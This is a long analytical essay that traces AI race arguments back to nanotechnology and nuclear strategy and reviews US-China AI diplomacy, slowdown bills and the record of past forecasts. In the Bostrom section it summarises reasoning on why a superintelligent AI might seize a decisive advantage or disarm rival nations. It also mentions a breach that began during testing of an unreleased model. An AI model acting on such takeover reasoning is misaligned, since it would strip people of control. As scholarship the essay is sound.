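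The two governments nevertheless agreed later that month to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*). A few days after the agreement, Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

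The dialogue had begun by 11 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and expected them to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to any global rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

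None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared testing methods might help them agree on what counts as dangerous, which they would need to do before agreeing on a limit. These gains are modest, but the nanotechnology debate never led to talks between governments.

### Laws to slow or stop development

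In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

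Critics quoted by Common Dreams thought the plan was too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody knows how to judge reliably what a new model might do, so approving models one at a time could give dangerous work official backing. This objection also weakens Amodei's promise to stop, because Anthropic would have to recognise that its methods were failing before a model did serious harm.

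Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place. As a national law, it would be what Drexler called local suppression. A more limited bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. The bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test with an unreleased model.

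Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what Congress would do. Trump would also have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

### How much time a lead can buy

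Suppose American companies lead China by L months of full-speed progress. They slow to a fraction k of full speed while China continues at full speed. Each month they lose 1 − k months of their lead, so China catches up after L/(1 − k) months. By then the American companies have made progress that would have taken kL/(1 − k) months at full speed. The extra time they have gained is the difference, which is exactly L months.

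A six-month lead therefore gives the companies six extra months of safety work before China catches up, whether they stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year. Amodei's "extra year or two" would require a lead at least that long if nothing slowed China.

If chip controls held China to three quarters of full speed, American companies with a six-month lead could work at half speed for two years before losing it. They would make a year's worth of progress in that time, so they would gain twelve extra months, compared with six if China ran at full speed. This is probably the strongest argument for combining a slowdown at home with restrictions abroad. But the restrictions also give China a reason to distrust an agreement to slow down together, which would gain the most time. If both countries slowed to half speed, the American companies would keep their lead and the extra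 time would have no fixed limit.

A follower that learns by copying would also slow down when the leader did, so the calculation underestimates the time gained if Chinese companies depend heavily on American discoveries. It overestimates the time gained if they can suddenly find a better method of their own.

### Testing the premises on AI

The claim that the technology is feasible is far stronger for AI than for nanotechnology. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, while AI systems already write software and break into computer networks. Superintelligence remains unproven, but a government can fear a rival with much better AI without believing in superintelligence.

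Competition is also closer in AI than it was in nanotechnology. In the late 1990s no country was close to molecular manufacturing, whereas several companies are now near the front in AI. But the closest rivals of the leading American companies are mostly other American companies, so one US law could slow them all. If Anthropic worries that OpenAI will continue when it stops, it has good reason to want such a law, and the same worry gives Congress little reason to refuse one.

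China is the rival that matters for the United States as a whole. Alberto, a commentator on AI, thinks China is so far behind that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. Trump also considers the United States ahead but treats this as a reason not to slow down. A large lead better supports Alberto's conclusion, because a country far ahead can delay for a limited time and stay ahead. If China is close behind, the United States would gain little time by slowing down alone, and an agreement with China would be worth more.

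It is harder to judge whether rivals would refuse to stop. Neither government has offered to slow down, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI, though he argued for one. But governments often reject a limit because they cannot tell whether the other side is keeping it. The most capable AI models need huge data centres full of chips that few companies can make, so an inspector has something physical to look for, much as with nuclear materials. Drexler had expected AI to be intangible software that a hacker might perfect in a basement.

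Licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues show how closely a government can track chips. The US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 of them for Chinese buyers by May, and none had shipped. But the records don't cover smuggling. Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China, and Chinese developers could rent computing power on such chips abroad. An agreement could probably still work despite some cheating on this scale if a dangerous training run needed far more chips than anyone could hide. It would be much harder to enforce if better methods reduced the number of chips required.

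The last premise is that a rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of racing. This is weaker for AI than for nanotechnology, because it matters much less who builds a superintelligence if nobody can control it. If its builders can control it, as Amodei believes, the premise regains most of its strength, since an authoritarian government could then use AI against its own people and its neighbours.

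Even then, the claim that a Chinese lead would do great harm needs an argument. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated." He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. A government that cannot answer these questions does not know how much extra risk to accept to stay ahead.

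## Did AI race arguments come from nanotechnology or from nuclear strategy?

AI race arguments came from both nuclear strategy and nanotechnology. The fear of a rival, the temptation to strike first and the hope that one authority could end the danger all go back to the first years of nuclear weapons, and people in the nanotechnology and AI debates borrowed them from that period. The nanotechnology debate added arguments about self-replicating machines, and the founders of AI risk research took these from Drexler and Gubrud. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" also appeared in the nanotechnology debate, but AI researchers seem to have coined it again independently.

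### What would count as evidence?

A citation is the best evidence that someone took an idea from an earlier debate. Yudkowsky cited Gubrud's paper when he explained why he wanted to build an AI quickly, so we can be confident of that link. Being on the same mailing list is weaker evidence, because two members may have got an idea separately from the same book. Shared wording can suggest copying, but two people can also come up with the same obvious phrase independently.

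The most useful arguments for tracing a line of descent are the ones that nuclear strategists had no reason to make. Anyone who had read about the Cold War might argue that a state that falls behind will be afraid. But Drexler and Yudkowsky both imagined tiny machines spreading across the world to destroy a dangerous technology, an idea that two people are much less likely to come up with independently. Scholars who compare old manuscripts use similar reasoning when they look for shared mistakes, because two scribes are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

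### What both debates took from the nuclear age

The argument that somebody worse will build a dangerous technology if we don't is at least as old as the atomic bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany seemed interested. Many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

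The Manhattan Project became the usual model of a crash programme. Gubrud used it as his standard for what an early assembler might cost. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Its members could have taken this model directly from nuclear history without knowing anything about assemblers.

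Both debates also rely on what the political scientist John Herz in 1950 called the *security dilemma*. A state arms itself to feel safe, its neighbours feel less safe and arm themselves in response, and everyone may end up in more danger, even if nobody is aggressive. Gubrud described the same problem in *Nanotechnology and International Security* without using the name. He wrote that separate armies within reach of each other could drift into war "even in the total absence of political conflict or ill-will".

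Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell whether a neighbour is preparing to attack or defend. Gubrud expected molecular manufacturing to favour the attacker, and outsiders would have struggled to tell an active shield from a weapon. Outsiders have a similar problem with AI, because a data centre that trains a program for customer service looks much like one that trains a program for war.

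Gubrud acknowledged that he took his theory of arms races and crises from Cold War strategy. He also thought the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 gave some indication of how assemblers would affect politics, and much of his forecast describes a similar history unfolding faster. In his account, the United States was willing to challenge the Soviet Union directly over missiles in Cuba because ballistic missiles had cut the warning of an attack to minutes.

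A model from the 1930s shows how little new theory he needed. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race between two states with equations that, for two similar states, become

dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = kx − ay + g.

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, k is how strongly each reacts to the other's weapons, a is how strongly the burden of its own weapons restrains it, and g is a constant grievance. Adding the equations shows that total armament, z = x + y, changes at the rate (k − a)z + 2g, so it levels off if a is larger than k and grows without limit if k is larger.

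Suppose k in Richardson's equations is 0.3 a year. If a is 0.4, the two states eventually stop building up. If automated factories make weapons so cheap that a falls to 0.1, their combined arsenal eventually doubles about every three and a half years, although neither state has become more hostile. Gubrud's replicators would reduce a almost to zero. The doubling time might then fall to fifteen minutes, but Gubrud could not have derived that figure from Richardson's equations, because it depends on how fast the replicators copy themselves.

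The idea of ending a race by putting one authority in charge is just as old. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology. The permanent members of the Security Council would have lost their veto in nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* attributes the plan's failure to Stalin's recognition that America's allies could easily outvote his own. Another obstacle was that the Americans meant to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet government wanted them destroyed first. Drexler's leading force and Amodei's coalition of democracies face the same difficulty, since their rivals would have to accept a period in which only the other side is armed.

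According to Dialogue Review, the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and so did the mathematician John von Neumann. In the late 1940s von Neumann also worked out in principle how a machine could build a copy of itself, which assemblers would have to do. Nuclear strategists had no use for this result because nuclear weapons don't copy themselves.

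### Why Bostrom's example was nuclear

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the American nuclear monopoly, rather than nanotechnological assemblers, as his example of a decisive strategic advantage. He then asked why an AI might use such an advantage when the United States had not. Dialogue Review summarises his reasons.

States rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might. If it valued every additional unit of resources equally, it would be indifferent between taking and refusing that bet, and would take it given a 51 percent chance of winning.

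People who try to seize power also have to worry about each other. If 60 percent of a population joins together to dominate the other 40 percent, a faction within the 60 may later turn on its allies. A single AI does not face this risk. A superintelligence could also make the decision to strike first much easier, because it might disarm every other country without killing anyone. A first strike in the 1940s would have meant destroying perhaps twenty Soviet cities, which would have been a terrible wrong and enormously expensive.

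So Bostrom was using the nuclear case partly to show its limits as a guide. The example is also weak evidence of where he found the idea, because a monopoly that really existed is a better illustration for general readers than a machine nobody has built, wherever an author first met the argument. His 2005 paper on singletons cites *Engines* and Gubrud, which is better evidence of what he had learned from the nanotechnology debate.

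### I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a self-improving AI is older than the nanotechnology debate. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

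Good's definition compares the machine with the cleverest individual, but individuals do not design computers alone. A machine could surpass each engineer and still contribute less than thousands of them working together. Hanson's later objection about small teams is largely about this difference between individual and collective ability.

Good also opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion 35 years later but, unlike Good, he had a deadline set by nanotechnology. Both men later reversed their positions. In notes from 1998, quoted in James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, which is an AI race argument that did not depend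 on nanotechnology.

Good's idea reached both debates partly through the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who quoted Good in a 1993 essay on the technological singularity. Gubrud cited that essay, and Yudkowsky took the word "Singularity" from Vinge. Gubrud added the military setting. He found it frightening that technology might outgrow human control, but thought it would be worse if that technology was "committed to warfare and divided against itself."

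Gubrud also disagreed with the view Yudkowsky and Bostrom later took about which technology should come first. He thought the worst case might be for assemblers to arrive when advanced AI already existed, because the AI would turn the breakthrough into weapons too fast for anyone to control. If assemblers came early, people would have more time to get used to them. Yudkowsky read Gubrud's paper and accepted the danger, but wanted AI to come first. He showed little interest in Gubrud's remedy, which was for countries to let treaty partners monitor their territory and eventually to share one system of international security.

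### People and institutions

The two debates shared people from the start, through the Extropians list. Drexler's later move to Oxford brought some of them together again. According to EA Forum's *Eric Drexler*, he was a senior research fellow at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and in 2018 he and Sandberg wrote a paper with the philosopher Toby Ord on why we see no sign of aliens.

Drexler's appointment came too late to be strong evidence that AI race arguments were inherited from nanotechnology. The institute opened in 2005, three years after Bostrom had discussed assemblers and superintelligence together in *Existential Risks*. Drexler's time in Oxford shows that he and Bostrom still had interests in common, but not how Bostrom first acquired them.

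The Foresight Institute brought people together earlier, at its 2005 Vision Weekend in San Francisco. The physicist Richard Jones argued there that nanotechnology should be more like biology and less like mechanical engineering. In *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, on his blog Soft Machines, he recalls meeting Drexler, Ralph Merkle and Aubrey de Grey, who is known for his work on ending ageing, at the event. People who came to such a gathering for one technology would hear about the others, although that does not show who persuaded whom.

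The Foresight Institute has since widened its purpose. EA Forum's *Foresight Institute* describes it as a nonprofit that promotes "transformative technology" in general. The institute's newsletter advertises a $10,000 prize for computer security alongside its older nanotechnology prizes. It also reports a speaker's view that people have neglected "multipolar scenarios", futures in which several powers coexist and none dominates. The institute discussed a similar choice between one leader and several when it focused on assemblers.

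### A term that did not travel

In 1997, Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take over in essentially any phase of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud needed such a term because he thought people had always set the limit on how many weapons a country could make. People get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. A factory with no people could, at least in principle, copy itself even without assemblers.

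The phrase did not catch on. Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he e-mailed friends for suggestions and that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". He did not love the name but liked the alternatives less. "Strong AI" already had another meaning in philosophy, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built good chess programs.

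Somebody pointed out Gubrud's paper to Goertzel a few years later. The two men worked near each other in Maryland but did not meet until Gubrud came to an AGI conference in 2010.

Legg tells much the same story in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He wanted a name for the old ambition of building a machine that could do many different things, not just play poker or turn text into speech, so he put "general" in the name. He says "none of us knew about" the 1997 paper, which came from a nanotechnology conference.

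I see no strong reason to doubt them, since both men readily credit Gubrud with the earlier use. The phrase is also easy to invent by adding "artificial" to "general intelligence", which psychologists had long used for what IQ tests are supposed to measure. The later use could still have come from Gubrud's through Yudkowsky, who knew Gubrud's paper and wrote a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book. He might have repeated the phrase to somebody who later forgot where it came from, but nobody has produced evidence that he did.

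Yudkowsky adopted Gubrud's account of the danger but not the term "AGI", and went on writing about "seed AI" and "transhuman AI". Legg and Goertzel came up with "AGI" without drawing on Gubrud's argument. Anyone who traced the history of AI race arguments by searching for that term would therefore miss Gubrud's influence on Yudkowsky, which is the connection that mattered, and find a link between Gubrud and Legg and Goertzel that probably never existed.

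Legg first meant "AGI" to name a field of study. Others soon began asking when AGI would arrive, which turned the term into a name for a kind of machine, and he thinks he perhaps should have defined it at the time. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes how the term spread from a small group of unfashionable researchers to the companies that now spend enormous sums pursuing AGI. By some older definitions, AI reached AGI several years ago, while others would still exclude GPT-6 Astra, whose release in September 2026 led OpenAI to suggest that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

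Goertzel told Musser that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. He was describing a limitation of the model, but Gubrud would have found the remark alarming. The arms race Gubrud described requires machines that can replace people in factories and on battlefields, whether or not they are creative. OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Globaia, similarly defines AGI by its ability to outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", but that definition omits the military uses that Gubrud's included.

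### How historians and critics see the lineage

In *The Visioneers* (2013), the historian Patrick McCray looked further back than the arms race and connected Drexler's nanotechnology to the 1970s campaign for space colonies. The physicist Gerard O'Neill led that campaign at a time when many people feared that the Earth was running out of resources. Drexler's early publications fit this account, including a 1979 paper on solar sails, listed on EA Forum, that he presented at a space manufacturing conference in Princeton. These roots in the pursuit of abundance rather than in war help explain why Drexler and the Extropians expected so much good from technologies that frightened them, and why few of them wanted to give those technologies up.

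Critics of the AI industry usually trace its ideas back to the Extropians. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to seven connected ideologies they called TESCREAL, an acronym that covers Extropianism, transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, among others. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) covers some of the same ground and begins with Yudkowsky, as Farrell notes in his review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). Jones, who also reviewed the book, agrees that some of the richest men in the world are acting on beliefs he calls "frankly unhinged".

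These critics are right that a small group's ideas now influence very large investments. But the lineage they trace explains the ambition to build AGI better than it explains the fear of losing a race to it. James Fearon and Karl Mueller, for example, reason about AI and war as scholars of international politics, and a general can worry about Chinese AI without having heard of the Extropians.

An argument's origins also don't determine whether it is correct. Jones had good technical reasons to doubt Drexler's machines, but those reasons concern friction, heat and the behaviour of molecules in water, and don't apply to software.

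### A verdict for each idea

In the table, "inherited" means people brought the idea to AI from the nanotechnology debate. "Shared ancestry" means both debates drew on something older, and "reinvented" means people working on AI probably came up with the idea separately.

| Idea | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone worse will build it if we stop | The Manhattan Project began from this fear | Shared ancestry |
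| Rivals may strike first out of fear | Gubrud took it from Cold War strategy | Shared ancestry |
| One authority should control the technology | The Baruch Plan; later Drexler and Bostrom | Shared ancestry |
| A machine that improves itself will advance explosively | Good's 1965 paper, partly by way of Vinge | Shared ancestry |
| A short lead can be decisive if growth is fast enough | Bostrom cited *Engines*; nuclear weapons do not multiply | Inherited |
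| Designs can wait for the machines that will run or build them | Yudkowsky adapted Drexler's design-ahead to seed AI | Inherited |
| Protective technologies should come before dangerous ones | Bostrom developed it with nanotechnology among his main cases | Inherited |
| A pivotal act could stop everyone else | Yudkowsky's example closely resembles an active shield | Inherited |
| Competitors will cut safety | Nanotechnologists mostly expected safe designs to be easier | Probably reinvented |
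| The term "artificial general intelligence" | Legg and Goertzel say they did not know of Gubrud's paper | Probably reinvented |

The race to the bottom on safety is the hardest of these arguments to classify. It could be called inherited from nanotechnology, because Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model of an AI race, knew Drexler's point that a comfortable lead allows caution. But Drexler mainly feared panic and war, whereas Shulman and Armstrong feared that the least careful developer would lose control of its AI. Nanotechnologists who accepted Merkle's reasoning had little cause to expect such an accident, so this part of the argument had to come from somewhere else.

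## What does the missing nanotechnology race say about AI race arguments?

The missing nanotechnology race is strong evidence that some of the people who later warned about AI were bad at predicting when a dangerous technology would arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether states would race to build such a technology once they could, because nobody ever came close to building an assembler. AI has the rivals, the money and the progress that has been measured, all of which nanotechnology lacked, so people can worry about an AI race without relying on the kind of guesswork that failed in the 1990s. They should still give up some of the dates, scenarios and advice that came with that guesswork.

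### The forecasts and the outcome

Drexler had named 2015 before the 1995 forecast that Yudkowsky used. In a 1993 contribution to *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a database of predictions, he wrote that "trends in miniaturization point to remarkable results around 2015". He expected devices the size of molecules and a million supercomputers that would fit in a pocket.

Yudkowsky put even odds on 2010 or earlier and expected nanowar before 2015, but elsewhere in the *Plan* he worried that the real deadline might be closer to 2005. The more optimistic forecasts gave later dates but were no more cautious. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would help overcome poverty and disease.

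By 2026 nobody had built an assembler, and no state had fought a nanowar or raced to prepare for one. Yudkowsky's 95 percent range for the arrival of nanotechnology ended in 2020, so he gave at most a 5 percent chance that it would not arrive by then.

The closest published work is probably a series of experiments by CBN Nano Technologies, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope examines a surface with a sharp metal tip, which can also push atoms around, but the tip's exact shape is uncertain and can change during use. The CBN researchers reversed this arrangement by moving a fairly flat piece of silicon over tall molecules fixed to the opposite surface. Each molecule serves as both a probe and a tool for one particular reaction.

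*Mechanosynthesis*, an article for people interested in cryonics, who have reason to hope for molecular repair, reports that these tools removed a chosen hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes other tools that placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, succeeding more than 90 percent of the time. The longest carbon structure had four atoms. The researchers call the result "a foundational capability for programmable atomically precise fabrication" (quoted in Future Timeline, 2026).

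This is a real advance, but a 90 percent success rate is far below what building a replicator would require. At that rate, the chance of making ten placements in a row without a failure is about 35 percent, and the chance of making a hundred is about 0.003 percent. Drexler's replicator of 150 million atoms, built two atoms at a time, would take 75 million placements. To have an even chance of finishing without a failure, the tools could fail only about once in 100 million attempts. The researchers can inspect each site and sometimes correct a mistake, which relaxes this requirement. But a single tool making one placement a second would still take more than two years to build one replicator, and the present tools have to be reloaded after use. The work also requires a very good vacuum and temperatures no higher than that of liquid nitrogen.

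### Why no race began

One reason was that prominent scientists said assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley made two objections, which he called "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". He argued that a machine would have to control too many atoms at once to control a reaction mechanically, and that an atom held by a tool might stick to it instead of going where it was wanted. Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for separate atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, and their shape and motion would determine which bonds formed.

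The CBN experiments support Drexler on this narrow point, since a tool can carry carbon to a chosen place and leave it there. They do not show that anyone could build a general-purpose assembler, and they came more than twenty years after the argument. None of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed in the meantime suggested that the Drexler–Smalley exchange had settled whether the technology was feasible.

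Smalley's opinion mattered because he was a leading spokesman for the kind of nanotechnology that was getting funded. MIT Technology Review described him as the director of a new $33 million centre at Rice University and one of a growing number of researchers who wanted to control the structure of materials down to a few atoms. According to *Drexler Smalley Debate*, an introduction to the exchange, he also believed that speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. The Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral source, links his attack on assemblers to a fear that Joy's article would endanger government funding. If that is right, the alarm about nanotechnology helped to prevent the race by making assemblers an embarrassment to funders.

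In *Wired article on Drexler*, Finney (2004) told the Extropians' list about a new magazine profile and called it a "sad article" about Drexler's declining status.

Meanwhile, public money went to materials science. The physicist Richard Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly expand research on molecular manufacturing. That is about $15 million a year, or 1 percent of what the United States budgeted for its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2015. Some official interest has survived, but for peaceful reasons. The U.S. Department of Energy emphasises savings of energy and materials in its description of a project on tools for three-dimensional mechanosynthesis (building by mechanically guided chemical reactions), and it includes clean energy and water purification among the applications.

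Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement about whether and how to proceed, while Jones thought the science was simply hard. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), a history of the field by a pseudonymous computational physicist, provides good evidence for Jones's view. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration planned to have programmable assembly working in parallel by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its published work was almost entirely theoretical, and the only experimental team to take part was Philip Moriarty's at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty's team spent ten months trying to work with diamond, obtained a few poor images of its surface, and switched to silicon.

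Work toward an assembler also produced nothing to sell along the way. Gubrud had predicted in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that research without a compelling threat behind it would need "immediate payoffs", but a machine that can place four carbon atoms makes nothing that customers want. Companies could sell better materials without working toward an assembler, so they had no reason to spend the profits on developing one.

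Gubrud was right about this, but he also relied on the fear of a rival's advantage, and that fear did not start a race. Defence ministries had decades to act on even a small chance that Drexler was right, and there is no public sign that any did. Either they thought the chance was negligible or they did not spend money on dangers that seemed so distant. Fear probably starts a race only after the technology looks close, which is when Gubrud expected one to start.

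### Open Philanthropy's assessment

GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, published the assessment as *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* in June 2015, the year Drexler had named. Open Philanthropy concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk".

Open Philanthropy did not dismiss the danger. It thought molecular manufacturing, if developed, would probably make it much easier to produce new weapons quickly and cheaply, and gave drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium as examples. Chris Phoenix, one of the people interviewed, suggested that the technology might lead to an arms race, or that one country might use force to stop another from getting it. Open Philanthropy's judgement was about timing and evidence, since there was no scientific consensus that molecular manufacturing was possible and no clear path to it.

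The assessment was brief and relied mainly on conversations with five people. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade if there were substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Moriarty, Jones and the scientist Adam Marblestone thought it was further away. The decade has now passed, but neither condition was met, so the outcome does not show that Drexler and Phoenix were wrong.

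The interviewees agreed more about whether there would be warning. They thought a sudden leap would be extremely unlikely to surprise anyone who followed the field closely, unless a government ran a secret Manhattan Project. If there will be years of warning, a government can monitor the research cheaply and postpone expensive or dangerous decisions. Open Philanthropy listed monitoring among the things a funder might do. Yudkowsky's programme, by contrast, was based on the assumption that waiting for clearer evidence would be fatal.

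### The case for distrusting the same people twice

A sceptic can use the nanotechnology debate as evidence against AI race arguments. A small group of clever people, most of them outside the relevant sciences, became convinced that a technology nobody had built would soon transform the world. They explained how it would drive its own growth, inferred that whoever had it first might rule everyone else, and gave urgent advice about what to do. They had answers when chemists objected, but the dates they predicted passed without the transformation. Several of them now say much the same about AI, with self-improvement in place of self-replication, and again nobody has observed the decisive step.

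The science writer Ball makes the comparison explicitly in *Techno-pipe dreams*. He recalls that thirty years ago nanotechnology was about to change everything, and he warns readers not to be "tricked again by Silicon Valley's magical thinking".

Sceptics can accept that AI is useful and still object to the method of arguing from physical limits. This method can easily show that a machine might copy itself in 1,000 seconds, but it leaves out the practical difficulties, such as a diamond surface that nobody can image. A community that selects members who find such arguments exciting will find it hard to notice what the arguments leave out.

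A short calculation shows how much a failure like this should lower confidence in a forecaster. Suppose someone in 2000 thought there was an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky was a reliable judge of such dates. If he was reliable, an outcome outside his 95 percent range had a 5 percent chance. Suppose it had a 50 percent chance if he was unreliable. The outcome was then ten times as likely if he was unreliable, so the odds that he was reliable fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1, a probability of about 29 percent. Someone who started with less confidence in him should have very little left.

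This is a good reason to discount his later dates. It is a weaker reason to discount everything said on the Extropians list, because its members disagreed. Brown predicted slow progress and no sudden winner, and Gubrud predicted that nobody would race while assemblers were still a long way off. They did better than Yudkowsky by asking who would do the design work and who would pay for it. (Brown was only partly right that design was the obstacle, since researchers got stuck on basic chemistry long before they had to design anything as complicated as a replicator.) The same questions are useful for judging AI forecasts.

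A forecaster's record also matters most when there is little other evidence. In 2000 nobody could measure how close the world was to an assembler, so readers had to rely largely on whichever forecasters they believed, but for AI there is now direct evidence.

### What the failed dates left untested

The nanotechnologists predicted that assemblers would arrive by a certain date, and they were wrong. Separately, they claimed that states would race to build assemblers if they came within reach. Gubrud expected a race only when success looked possible within about five years. That condition has never been met, so the absence of a race does not contradict his claim.

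The absence of a nanotechnology race does not support Gubrud either, because a conditional claim is not confirmed when its condition stays false. Someone who defended every failed forecast by saying its condition was never met could never be shown to be wrong. The defence works here only because Gubrud stated the condition beforehand.

AI comes much closer to meeting it. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 percent in a year, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate the four companies spend $150 million, the amount Jones wanted for a decade of research, in less than two hours. Unlike assemblers, AI also earns money while it is still being developed. Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by the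 end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026).

Progress in AI is also measurable. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected set in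 September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

None of these figures shows that superintelligence is near, and a sceptic can reasonably say that the proper counterpart of an assembler is a self-improving AI rather than a chatbot. The evidence on self-improving AI is mixed. In *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Reuters (September 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent six months earlier, but Anthropic used its own models to make that estimate. In an independent test described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had AI agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied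 the questions rejected both results.

An AI race can happen before this dispute ends. Companies already compete to build better models, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. This gives the conditional claim some support, but it is not a clean test, because Gubrud expected governments to race out of fear of each other, and most of the money in AI comes from companies that expect to make a profit. Those companies would probably compete even in a peaceful world with only one government.

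| | Molecular manufacturing | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility shown | Single reactions at chosen sites, but no assembler | Capable systems in wide use, but no superintelligence |
| Commercial return | Almost none before a working factory | Tens of billions of dollars a year already |
| Number of rivals | A few small research groups | Several American companies close together, with Chinese companies also competing |
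| Visibility of progress | High, unless a government works in secret | High for released models, lower for models and methods that companies keep private |
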